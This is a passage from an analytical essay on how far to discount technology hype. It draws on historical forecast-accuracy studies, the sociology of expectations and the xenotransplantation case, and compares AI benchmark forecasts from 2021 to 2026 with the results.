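In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) compares the score with Kahn and Wiener's confidence. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. They separately listed 25 "less likely" innovations, at odds from one to five against to five to one in favour. Muehlhauser reasons that they must have given the main 100 a higher probability than the top of that range, which is 83 per cent. If so, halving their confidence would have been about right for the list as a whole but badly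 wrong for computing.

A miss on Albright's scale does not always mean that the technology failed. Some of the 55 per cent were graded "Not Yet", meaning that the prediction had not happened but still might. Others were for things that engineers could build but customers did not want, such as the automated grocery shops described in *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998). Kay thinks that anyone in 1966 who projected the recent pace of change forward would have expected far too much progress in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics.

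Albright attributes computing's better record to decades of steady trends in its capabilities and costs. Falling costs made it cheaper to innovate, which let more people contribute, which kept costs falling. Other studies found the same difference between fields. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* gives forecasts made in the 1990s for 2020 an average accuracy of 0.76 out of 1, with technologies for handling information scoring significantly better than those meant to have physical effects. Its headline figure, that 89 per cent of the forecasts named directions of research that paid off, is less impressive than it looks because it includes directions that merely "remain promising".

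Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) also found, in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but they could not explain why from their data. They tested nine features of a forecast and found that only two, the method and the time horizon, had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate, and in related work Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, found that accuracy was lower beyond about ten years. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen.

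Fye and colleagues found that the forecasts they studied were as likely to be too late as too early, so their study does not support the usual hype discount, which adds years to every forecast. The study may undercount forecasts that were too early, however, because a forecast's timing can only be checked once the event has happened, which leaves out predictions that are overdue.

The hit rate also depends on who scores the predictions. The futurist Andy Hines and colleagues scored their own at about 67 per cent, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78 per cent for his, both well above what Albright's independent panel gave Kahn and Wiener. Easy predictions also raise the score. Luu, who scored several well-known forecasters, gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100 per cent, and attributes this to Caplan's very conservative predictions and to his taking the other side of other people's bad bets.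 Someone who bets only against the wildest promises can have a perfect record without knowing which of the more plausible ones will come true.

People who dismiss a forecast of change are themselves forecasting that things will stay much the same. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) checked predictions of both kinds made by Americans in that period. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions that the status quo would continue were not significantly more accurate than predictions of change. Technical expertise helped only weakly, if at all. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Warnings about AI are largely predictions of effects, as are assurances that the effects will be mild, so Wise's result is a reason for less confidence in both.

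### The missing comparison

*What's Behind Technological Hype?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that many highly touted technologies are seriously over-hyped and cites record losses by start-ups. That may well be right, but showing that promotion is a bad sign would also require evidence that promoted technologies fail more often than unpromoted ones.

Suppose companies and the press heavily promote 100 of 1,000 new technologies, and 40 of those 100 succeed. That success rate is about the share of Gartner's tracked innovations that Raskino said reach the plateau. The numbers below for the other 900 are invented to illustrate two possibilities.

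| Technologies | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily promoted | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Not promoted, if most fail | 90 | 810 | 10% |
| Not promoted, if most succeed | 540 | 360 | 60% |

Heavy promotion is a good sign if most technologies that got little promotion fail, and a bad sign if most of them succeed. In the first case, a promoted technology is four times as likely to succeed as one that got little promotion, even though most promoted ones still fail. The success rate of promoted technologies is the same in both cases, so we can't tell which is true from a list of famous flops, however long.

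The first possibility seems more likely. Investors and companies choose what to promote partly because it appears to work, and many ideas never become products. But this is a guess, because the real table is missing data.

| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily promoted | Railways, radio, the internet | Airships, Hyperloop |
| Little promoted | Insulin, polyester, the laser | Hardly any on record |

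Most of the cases from Goldfarb and Kirsch, and from Sorescu and colleagues, belong in the left-hand column, because both studies started from innovations that mattered. Mullany's counts of Gartner's charts belong in the top row. Forecasters' mistakes add cases to both the column and the row. In *A brief history of the future of manufacturing*, Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2007) found that 1980s integration technologies fell short of expectations, while internet use in the 1990s far exceeded forecasts. According to *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, wireless telephony surprised even some of its promoters. In 1879 investors would pay only $50 for shares with a face value of $100 in Alexander Graham Bell's telephone company.

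The bottom right-hand cell is almost empty because a technology that nobody promoted or used leaves little record except perhaps a patent. Without a count of such technologies, nobody can calculate how often unpromoted technologies fail, or how strongly promotion predicts success or failure.

The sorting is also rough. A technology owned by a university or a diversified company could get heavy newspaper coverage without a share bubble, because investors could not buy shares in that technology alone. Some of the "little promoted" successes may therefore be in the wrong row.

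Finance researchers can compare all the outcomes because every listed company has a share price. Histories of bubbles mostly describe the ones that burst, so Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017), in *Bubbles for Fama*, examined every case since 1928 in which an American industry's shares more than doubled within two years and beat the market by more than 100 percentage points. In 21 of the 40 cases, the shares fell by at least 40 per cent within the next two years. Health companies were among the other 19. Their shares doubled between 1976 and 1978, then rose by more than 65 per cent a year for another three years.

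An industry that had beaten the market by 50 per cent over two years had a 20 per cent chance of a crash. The chance rose to 53 per cent for industries that had beaten the market by 100 per cent, and to 80 per cent for those that had beaten it by 150 per cent. The 40 cases are not fully independent, since four were parts of the dot-com boom, but the pattern also held in other countries. Extreme excitement about an industry therefore predicts a higher chance of a crash in its share price. The average return after a doubling was still no worse than the market's, because the industries that kept rising made up for those that crashed.

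The industries whose share prices crashed include cars, chemicals and electrical equipment at the end of the 1920s, and computer hardware and software around 2000. None of these technologies failed. The clearest evidence that disappointment follows hype is therefore about shareholder returns, and we can infer little from it about whether the products worked.

A similar test for technologies would need a list drawn up before the results were known, such as every patent granted in one field in one year. Researchers would measure how much publicity each invention received at the time and check twenty years later which ones people were using. The list would include failures that got little publicity as well as famous ones.

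## How promises about technology become inflated

People who want to develop a new technology usually need money, staff and permission before they have anything to show, so they can offer only promises about what it will do. The sociology of expectations, a branch of science and technology studies, examines how people make such promises, how the promises spread, and how they affect the technology. This research helps explain why promises go beyond the evidence even when nobody lies, and which speakers are most likely to overstate.

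### From promise to requirement

Van Lente (1993) argues in *Promising technology* that promises turn into requirements. He traces this in a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the worldwide race to build high-definition television, and the rise of synthetic membranes, thin sheets that let some substances through and hold others back, and can be used to take the salt out of seawater. Van Lente, who also worked on the membrane case with Arie Rip, describes a community forming around a technology that was still only a possibility.

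Suppose, as a simplified example, that a few chemists have made membranes that work in the laboratory. To fund further work, they tell a ministry and several companies what membranes could do for industry. The companies cannot check this, but each knows that its competitors have heard the same thing and might succeed first. So one company starts a small research programme. Another takes that programme as a sign that membranes are worth pursuing and starts its own. Each programme makes the other company more confident, although neither company has learned anything new about membranes.

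By this point the promise has become an obligation. Chemists who suggested that membranes could make fresh water cheaply, for example, now have to meet a target, such as a sheet that lasts three years in seawater. Universities without a membrane group have to explain why they lack one. Joly and Le Renard (2021), who studied genetics and nuclear energy, note that promises can make a new technology look like a necessity.

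In exchange, sponsors protect the work. At AKZO, expectations shaped the research agenda and protected the project. Sponsors tolerate slow progress for a few years because the target lies in the future, and researchers use the time to replace the broad promise with more specific ones. After several rounds, the results may or may not catch up with the promise.

When results fall short, promoters can blame too little money, too much regulation, or a society that was not ready. Pesch (2019), in *Democracy versus innovation*, complains that promoters find such arguments easily while nobody examines their credibility. The excuses are sometimes true, which makes them hard to refute, and blaming a lack of money turns a failure into a reason for more funding. Promoters can also move to another field. Brown (2003), in *Hope Against Hype*, describes groups of researchers and backers that break up after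 a disappointment and regroup around a newer field that has not yet disappointed anyone.

Competition for money inflates promises about technology. *The business of expectations* (Pollock and Williams, 2010) quotes an argument by Geels and Smit that promoters set early promises high to attract sponsors, and that forecasters are not ignorant or short-sighted. But promises can also become inflated without deliberate exaggeration. Suppose five teams honestly estimate that a product will take 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 years. If it actually takes 10, the teams are right on average, but a sponsor who backs the team with the shortest estimate will fund a promise that is four years too optimistic.

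People who exaggerate tend to lose less from it than the people who believe them. Brown and Michael (2003) point out in *A Sociology of Expectations* that entrepreneurs gain as soon as share prices rise, while investors, patients and governments bear most of the later losses. In Iceland, the genetics company deCODE won support for commercial use of the population's genetic records partly by offering the prospect of new drugs and a share of the profits. The government had pressed for Icelanders to be able to buy deCODE's shares before they were listed, and many invested large sums. By October 2002 the shares had lost more than nine-tenths of their value.

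### How people remember a promise that failed

Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. The idea was in disrepute until gene transfer offered a way to give pig tissue some human immune markers, so that a patient's body might accept it. In the early 1990s, a leading British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. About ten years after this excitement, Brown and Michael interviewed researchers, surgeons, regulators and patients' representatives about their earlier expectations.

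A regulator remembered that whole-organ transplants from animals had seemed "just round the corner". People thought researchers only had to overcome hyperacute rejection, the immune system's rapid attack on a foreign organ, but other immune barriers came after it. A researcher remembered heart surgeons talking as if everyone would automatically get a pig's heart at fifty.

The promise had also shaped the regulator's committee, which included a transplant surgeon but no neurologist. People were expecting whole organs, and hardly anyone had planned for grafts of animal cells into the brain. The promise affected what researchers could do to animals too, since they justified severe experiments on monkeys by the expected benefits. One committee member later told Brown and Michael that these benefits had been "grossly overestimated".

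The drug company Novartis withdrew its funding from the British company Imutran almost overnight, just as reports leaked that negative findings had been concealed. Brown explains this sudden end with Van Lente's idea that as doubts grow, advocates have to sound more confident to keep their supporters, until they can no longer do so. If so, public confidence may be highest shortly before a collapse, which makes confidence a poor guide to how the work is going.

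Brown and Michael were most interested in how people used these memories. They asked whether stem cells, then a newer hope, would go the same way. A kidney surgeon thought they would not, because putting a pig's kidney into a person goes against basic biology and stem cells would not face the same obstacles. A biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute, the Scottish centre known for cloning, expected stem cells to hit the "same brick walls", because researchers were again chasing money and had the same reasons to hype.

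Both speakers agreed on what had happened to xenotransplantation but drew opposite forecasts about stem cells from it. The surgeon blamed the biology and so did not count it as a precedent for stem cells, while the researcher blamed the incentives and did. People who compare AI with earlier disappointments must also decide which ones count as precedents, and they can disagree about that even if they remember the history accurately.

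Brown and Michael also found circular reasoning in the usual story of early optimism followed by disappointment. People take high hopes as a sign that a field is young, then distrust those hopes because the field is young. This reasoning provides no evidence about whether the field's methods work.

### Who is most certain

The people who know most about a technology sometimes sound less sure of it than people further from the research. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied how engineers developed guidance systems for nuclear missiles, described a pattern called the certainty trough, in which uncertainty is lowest at a middle distance from the research. Uncertainty is high among the people who produce the knowledge, because they have seen experiments go wrong. It is lower among those who use the knowledge without producing it, and rises again among outsiders and supporters of rival technologies,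 who often object on moral, economic or political grounds.

Brown and Michael found much the same pattern in xenotransplantation, but they amended MacKenzie's account in two ways. First, they noticed that one person can occupy two positions. A scientist who is cautious in the laboratory may make strong claims to investors, acting then as a user of the research instead of its producer. Second, MacKenzie's trough stays the same width over time, but their interviewees remembered it narrowing as problems emerged and fewer people remained certain.

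| Position | MacKenzie's certainty trough | Brown and Michael on xenotransplantation |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Very uncertain | Uncertain in the laboratory, confident when raising money |
| Users, such as patients and policymakers | Most certain | Hopeful at first, less so as problems emerged |
| Outsiders and supporters of rivals | Very uncertain | Uncertain, for example because of objections to using animals |

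The surgeon's comments fit this account too. The surgeon had worked on transplant immunology and knew the obstacles facing pig organs in detail, but was further from stem cell research and more hopeful about it. An expert in one technology may therefore be an optimistic user of another.

The patients Brown describes do not fit the certainty trough neatly. Members of a discussion group for people with Parkinson's disease followed medical news closely, but they had become sceptical after hearing of many breakthroughs that came to nothing. One suggested that researchers should hold back general announcements until a treatment was 12 to 18 months from public use. As potential users, these patients should have been among the most certain, but repeated disappointment seems to have taught them the caution that researchers learn in the laboratory.

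This is useful evidence about whom to believe, but it comes from a few dozen conversations at most, with people looking back on a disappointment. The surgeon admitted to speaking with hindsight. Nobody had recorded how certain each group was in 1992, so the claim that the trough narrowed depends on the interviewees' memories.

Readers can still use the pattern by asking what role someone is speaking in. An engineer's claim deserves a larger discount in a pitch to investors than in a technical discussion with colleagues. The pattern doesn't justify discounting everything an insider says, and it suggests that claims by confident users and commentators may need a larger discount than those by cautious researchers.

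### Promises that help bring about what they describe

Sociologists call a statement performative when making it helps to change the world it describes. Nerlich (2017) explains that when people portray a technology's future in a certain way, they prompt others to act now, for instance by investing, and those actions bring that future closer.

The standard example is Moore's law. In the 1960s Gordon Moore predicted that microchips would keep growing more complex at an exponential rate. Chip companies believed him, paid for the research that further miniaturisation needed, and planned their products around the prediction. It came true because companies acted on it, which gave other companies a reason to do the same. Van Lente, whom Pollock and Williams quote, stresses that making the prediction was not enough by itself.

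An inflated promise can raise the chance that it comes true. Suppose the evidence gives a new battery a 20 per cent chance of reaching shops within ten years, and its makers tell investors the chance is 60 per cent. That claim is hype, because the evidence does not support it. But it raises money, which pays for more engineers, and the chance rises to 35 per cent. Anyone who recognised the hype and kept to the 20 per cent estimate would now be too sceptical. If the battery does reach the shops, the makers will say they were right, although their original figure was three times what the evidence supported.

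Pollock and Williams object to taking this idea too far. If belief were enough to fulfil a promise, any rumour that spread widely would come true, and the quality of the evidence behind the promise would not matter. Xenotransplantation had money, patient groups and a regulator, but the results of the animal studies were still poor. Even when everyone who seems to matter shares a belief, newcomers to the field may challenge it.

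To describe these different outcomes, Pollock and Williams use MacKenzie's later work on the Black-Scholes-Merton model, a mathematical model of the value of financial derivatives. MacKenzie distinguishes four cases. Using a theory may have little observable effect, or it may make some difference. It may also make the world more like the theory, as with a self-fulfilling prophecy, or less like the theory, which MacKenzie calls counter-performativity.

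Counter-performativity, in which a prediction leads people to act in ways that make it false, matters more for warnings than for promises. A company that predicts a new product wants people to make the prediction come true, but someone who warns of an accident usually wants people to prevent it. If engineers take a warning seriously and fix the fault, the accident never happens, and a later observer may wrongly count the warning as hype. Scoring warnings the same way as promises would therefore make the most effective warnings look the least accurate.

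### Firms that sell expectations

Industry analysts, as well as promoters, shape expectations about new technologies. Their firms sell predictions, rankings and advice to companies that might buy the technologies. Pollock and Williams, in *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future*, describe a $6 billion industry of several hundred firms, led by Gartner. They call these firms promissory organisations because the firms both make claims about the future and judge other people's claims.

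In *The business of expectations*, Pollock and Williams use three episodes to show how Gartner's influence varies. In the first, one of them spent almost a year observing an English council that was choosing software to manage its dealings with the public. The favourite was a young company unknown to Gartner's analysts, one of whom wrote that its proposal was not necessarily in the council's best interests. The company replied that Gartner had no category for what it sold. Another analyst then met the company, was impressed, and told the council not to read too much into the company's obscurity. The council dropped the company soon afterwards. Some staff already had doubts, so Gartner may not have decided the matter, but being outside its categories hurt the company.

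Gartner's best-known ranking, the Magic Quadrant, sorts software suppliers by how complete their vision is and how well they can carry it out. Critics call it subjective, and others in the industry think it can determine whether a technology succeeds or fails. Gartner defends it with procedures that resemble academic review. One analyst said a paper took 42 days to publish, and that up to 16 or 17 people might review a controversial one.

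The other episode took place at a conference, where a Gartner analyst reviewed old predictions in front of more than 200 people. One, from 1996, was that distance learning would be mainstream on 80 per cent of campuses by 2001. Very few people raised their hands to say this had happened. The audience laughed when the analyst then mentioned an earlier prediction that Western Governors University, an online institution founded by a group of American states, would have a dramatic impact.

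Pollock and Williams conclude that failed predictions of this sort seem to do Gartner little harm. The firm works hard to defend a ranking that decides which suppliers win contracts, but it can drop a broad vision of the future without embarrassment. Other scholars had argued that broken promises damage reputations, and both views may be right about different kinds of claims. If so, a specific forecast that its maker will have to defend deserves more weight than a sweeping one that nobody will check.

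The audience may also have laughed too soon. The analyst was wrong about the timing but closer to right about Western Governors itself, which has since become one of the largest universities in the United States.

Rip calls Gartner's hype cycle a "folk theory", an idea whose strength comes more from wide acceptance than from systematic testing. Pollock and Williams think the label neglects the work behind analysts' products, including their constant conversations with software users. That work can explain why clients trust the chart, but it doesn't show that technologies follow it, and the counts from Gartner's charts suggest that most do not.

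Industry analysts can lower expectations as well as raise them. Their clients pay them to be critical of suppliers, and a poor ranking can deflate an exaggerated promise. Suppliers have adapted by hiring specialists who coach them on what analysts find credible. A start-up may now add market estimates and adoption figures to a bold story as early as its first meeting with an analyst. Someone who discounts only extravagant language will miss promises that professionals have made to sound moderate.

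### Studying hype without prejudging it

Some researchers who follow these firms now want to establish a field called Hype Studies. They ask scholars to study what hype does in each case without presuming that it is true or false. Hype may mislead investors and create a bubble, or it may help people cooperate on something that works. They also want studies that follow a promise for many years, to show how people revise it after the early excitement. Counts of web searches and news articles can measure how much people talk about a technology, but not how much a particular claim influences decisions.

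This rule is sensible for research, since a scholar who has already decided that a promise is empty is unlikely to notice what it accomplished. It is less helpful to someone who has to decide now whether to believe a claim, because that requires looking at the evidence. *Assessing Expectations* (Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink, 2011) discusses this problem for ethicists, who risk debating whether a future technology is desirable without checking whether it is plausible.

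The sociology of expectations provides no estimate of how often promises about technology fail. The agenda of the Expectations Network's 2003 workshop, *Expectations in Science & Technology*, included the question of whether cycles of hype and disappointment are a general phenomenon. Case studies of much-discussed technologies cannot answer that question, and nobody has counted the modest promises that researchers quietly kept. Pollock and Williams say their classification is not meant to help anyone judge whether a prediction is accurate.

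The answer would also depend on when someone counted. In 2003 xenotransplantation looked like a clear failure, and the Roslin researcher wondered whether it would ever have a second phase. In January 2022 surgeons in Baltimore transplanted a genetically modified pig's heart into a living patient, and in March 2024 surgeons in Boston did the same with a pig's kidney. Both patients died within about two months. The promise of the 1990s remains unfulfilled, but a count made today would have to list it as unfinished rather than as a failure.

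Research in this field supports discounting claims that helped someone win money, attention or permission. Its case studies offer consistent explanations for why such claims grow, and they give reasons to expect the largest exaggerations where the results are furthest in the future and the speaker loses little by being wrong. They do not establish whether the discount should be 10% or 90%.

### Fearful expectations

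Sociologists have written less about fears of new technology than about hopes for it, but they have noticed that the two often grow together. Brown argues that exaggerating what biotechnology can do also inflates worries about it, because a technique powerful enough to transform medicine sounds powerful enough to cause a disaster. Selin (2006) describes nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, as full of both promises and threats from the start. The most famous threat was "grey goo", a mass of tiny machines that multiply out of control.

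People who base a warning on promoters' estimates of a technology's power repeat the promoters' exaggeration, a habit that the technology scholar Lee Vinsel calls criti-hype. But warnings can also come from other evidence, such as an animal experiment or an accident in a similar industry. The warning about animal disease in xenotransplantation, for example, did not depend on the transplants working well, because an infection might have passed from the donor animal to the patient even if the operation failed.

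Promoters often play down fears about their own technology. Advocates of nanotechnology tended to present it as revolutionary when describing its benefits and as fairly ordinary when discussing its risks. When suppliers do spread fear, they may direct it at competitors. Pollock and Williams mention software companies that announce future products to create uncertainty and doubt about a competitor's technology. In both cases, promoters have the least reason to exaggerate fears that would hurt their own product.

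*Promising pessimism* (Tutton, 2011) examined the filings that three life-science companies, including deCODE, made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In them, the companies projected optimistic futures but also listed possible failures, disappointments and financial losses. So deCODE, whose promise had attracted so many Icelandic savers, was also telling investors in writing how things could go wrong.

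Companies have legal reasons to publish such lists, since warning investors in advance helps protect them if those investors later sue. A company will therefore list remote risks as well as likely ones. Because a standard warning would appear whether the risk was remote or likely, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and it should barely change a reader's mind. An unusually specific warning, or one added after an event, is more informative. Tutton's three companies were also warning mainly about harm to their own business, so their filings provide little evidence of how people exaggerate dangers to the public.

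Press coverage can also inflate fears. In *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, Audétat (2022) asks why pessimistic stories about disruption and artificial intelligence have attracted so much public attention. Part of the answer may be selection, which can inflate warnings much as it inflates promises. If ten researchers give honest estimates of a danger and a journalist quotes only the most alarming one, readers will see an exaggerated fear even though no researcher exaggerated. The sensible correction is to find out what the other nine think, and they may also be worried.

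Fears about a technology can also lead to testing requirements. If officials accept that pig organs might carry an infection into people, researchers have to test the animals before anyone receives a transplant. Unlike a promise of future profits, this requirement produces evidence, which can show that the fear was overstated or understated.

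## Forecasts of AI capability compared with results

Researchers have collected AI forecasts with dates and numbers and later checked them, so the right discount for hype is easier to estimate for AI than for most technologies.

### The early promises and the AI winters

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

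In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not had the impact its researchers had promised, and Britain stopped funding most AI research. The American military also lost patience and cut its funding in the same years. This was the first AI winter. A second began around 1987, when companies stopped buying the expensive specialised computers that ran many expert systems.

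Simon promised that machines would be able to do every job within twenty years, and people who discounted that promise were right. More than sixty years later, in 2026, machines still cannot do every job. Failed predictions like this one are a large part of why people distrust promises about AI. But people repeat them because they failed so badly, so they are weak evidence of what most researchers expected.

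In 2016, the research group AI Impacts ran a survey, led by Katja Grace, in which 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, including writing high school essays and folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events six years later, after ChatGPT had appeared, and judged their overall record "just right".

### Test scores from 2021 to 2023

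In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four standard tests, or benchmarks, by the end of June in each of the next four years. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

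One test was MATH, a collection of problems from mathematics competitions. The best system scored 6.9 per cent on it in 2021, and the forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3 per cent. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, they expected 57 per cent and the result was 68 per cent. The forecasters had considered scores this high very unlikely on both tests.

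Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than forecast. The exception was a test that uses pictures altered to fool the system, on which progress was somewhat slower than forecast. This is a concern for safety because it suggests that AI was becoming more capable faster than expected without becoming harder to trick at the expected rate.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had simply been careless. He had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI, for a separate forecast of the 2026 MATH score, and the June 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. He had also thought the Hypermind forecasters surprisingly bold when they predicted more than 50 per cent by 2025. When his group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

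By June 2023 the best AI scores were 69.6 per cent on the MATH test and 86.4 per cent on the MMLU test. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, ranked five sets of forecasts for the two tests. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were about equally accurate. They ranked ahead of forecasts by AI experts and superforecasters from a separate tournament, and by the Hypermind forecasters. Steinhardt slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU.

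Steinhardt's ranking included Steinhardt's own forecasts, and the tournament forecasters' places in it depend on estimates because the tournament had asked about 2024 instead of 2023. The ranking still helps explain why people were wrong. Many superforecasters first answered around July 2022, when a new system, Minerva, raised the best MATH score from 7 to 50 per cent. They gave only a 5 per cent chance to a score above 55 per cent in 2024. Some of them probably did not know what AI could already do, an error that has little to do with excitement or scepticism about the future.

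### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. They answered 172 questions, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 were known.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability that each group of forecasters had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three are about benchmark scores, including scores on QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. The fourth is about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

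| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the 2025 Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

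If a reader in 2022 had halved every expert forecast to discount for hype, the carbon capture forecast would have fallen from 0.60 to 0.30 million tonnes, still thirty times too high but much closer to the result. The Olympiad forecast would have fallen from 8.6 to 4.3 per cent, further from what happened. Kahn and Wiener's 1967 forecasts split in a similar way, with those about computing doing far better than those about anything engineers had to build at scale.

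An earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, found that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

Experts and superforecasters scored almost the same across all 38 questions. Neither group's individual forecasts beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions asked about rare events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly. Assuming no change would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat extending the trend.

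### People who follow AI closely

Another group's forecasts were more accurate. At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a publication that explains AI progress, invited its readers to forecast 2025, and 421 people answered. Most had worked in or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10 per cent chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. A sceptic would expect this group to be especially prone to hype.

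Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when they answered | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
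| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were close on two tests, too high on one and too low on two. OpenAI's o3 model raised several of the starting scores soon after the survey opened, so some respondents had better information than the table suggests.

The forecasters also predicted how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its models. They gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high. A high rating meant, among other things, that a model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make such a weapon. OpenAI did raise the rating. Many of the forecasters had not expected models to be of real use to non-experts. Although the group worried about AI more than most people do, it underestimated AI's capability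 on this question.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421, made a new forecast of AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. METR, the AI testing group where Cotra now works, had measured about five hours for the best model at 50 per cent success. Cotra expected about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. In February METR measured about 12 hours for a newer model, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that the January forecast was much too low and that the figure would probably pass 100 hours.

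On 20 November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would reach roughly 35 hours by the end of December, inside Cotra's original range. The November tasks were new and harder, so the comparison is loose. But it looks as if Cotra's first forecast was good and the correction went too far, as can happen after a surprise.

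### The expert panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters the same kinds of questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results, in which most forecasts were far more cautious than warnings by heads of AI companies that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was close.

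The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts answered a question in August and September 2025 about the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, appeared in November 2026 and was made with AI.

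The median expert gave the event a 60 per cent chance by 2040, so its happening does not make the forecast wrong. But the panel was badly off on timing. Spread evenly over the fifteen years to 2040, a 60 per cent chance is 4 percentage points a year, or about 5 per cent by November 2026. Forecasters who expected progress to build up slowly would have given an even lower chance by that date.

Experts also underestimated AI progress in computer programming. In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 14 per cent on the hard problems of a coding test called LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published these forecasts in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33 per cent. A reader objected that the score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2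 solved five while earlier models had collectively solved three. That is a fair objection to the size of the jump, but the median forecast was still too slow, since it allowed five years to reach that score. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60 per cent by 2030, so some of the panel were less cautious than the median.

The panel then revised its views modestly. Between April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute again asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards rate 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

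Panellists also gave an 80 per cent chance that by 2100 most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as a system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of their field on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. If this happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

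The same survey asked for forecasts of METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Some of the panel's headline figures need careful reading. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) criticises questions about whether progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. The institute asked what share of panellists would choose each description in 2030, then reported the answers as the chance of each scenario. Someone who was sure that 23 per cent of panellists would choose "rapid" would answer 23 per cent, even if they thought there was almost no chance of rapid progress.

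### Scoring the company leaders

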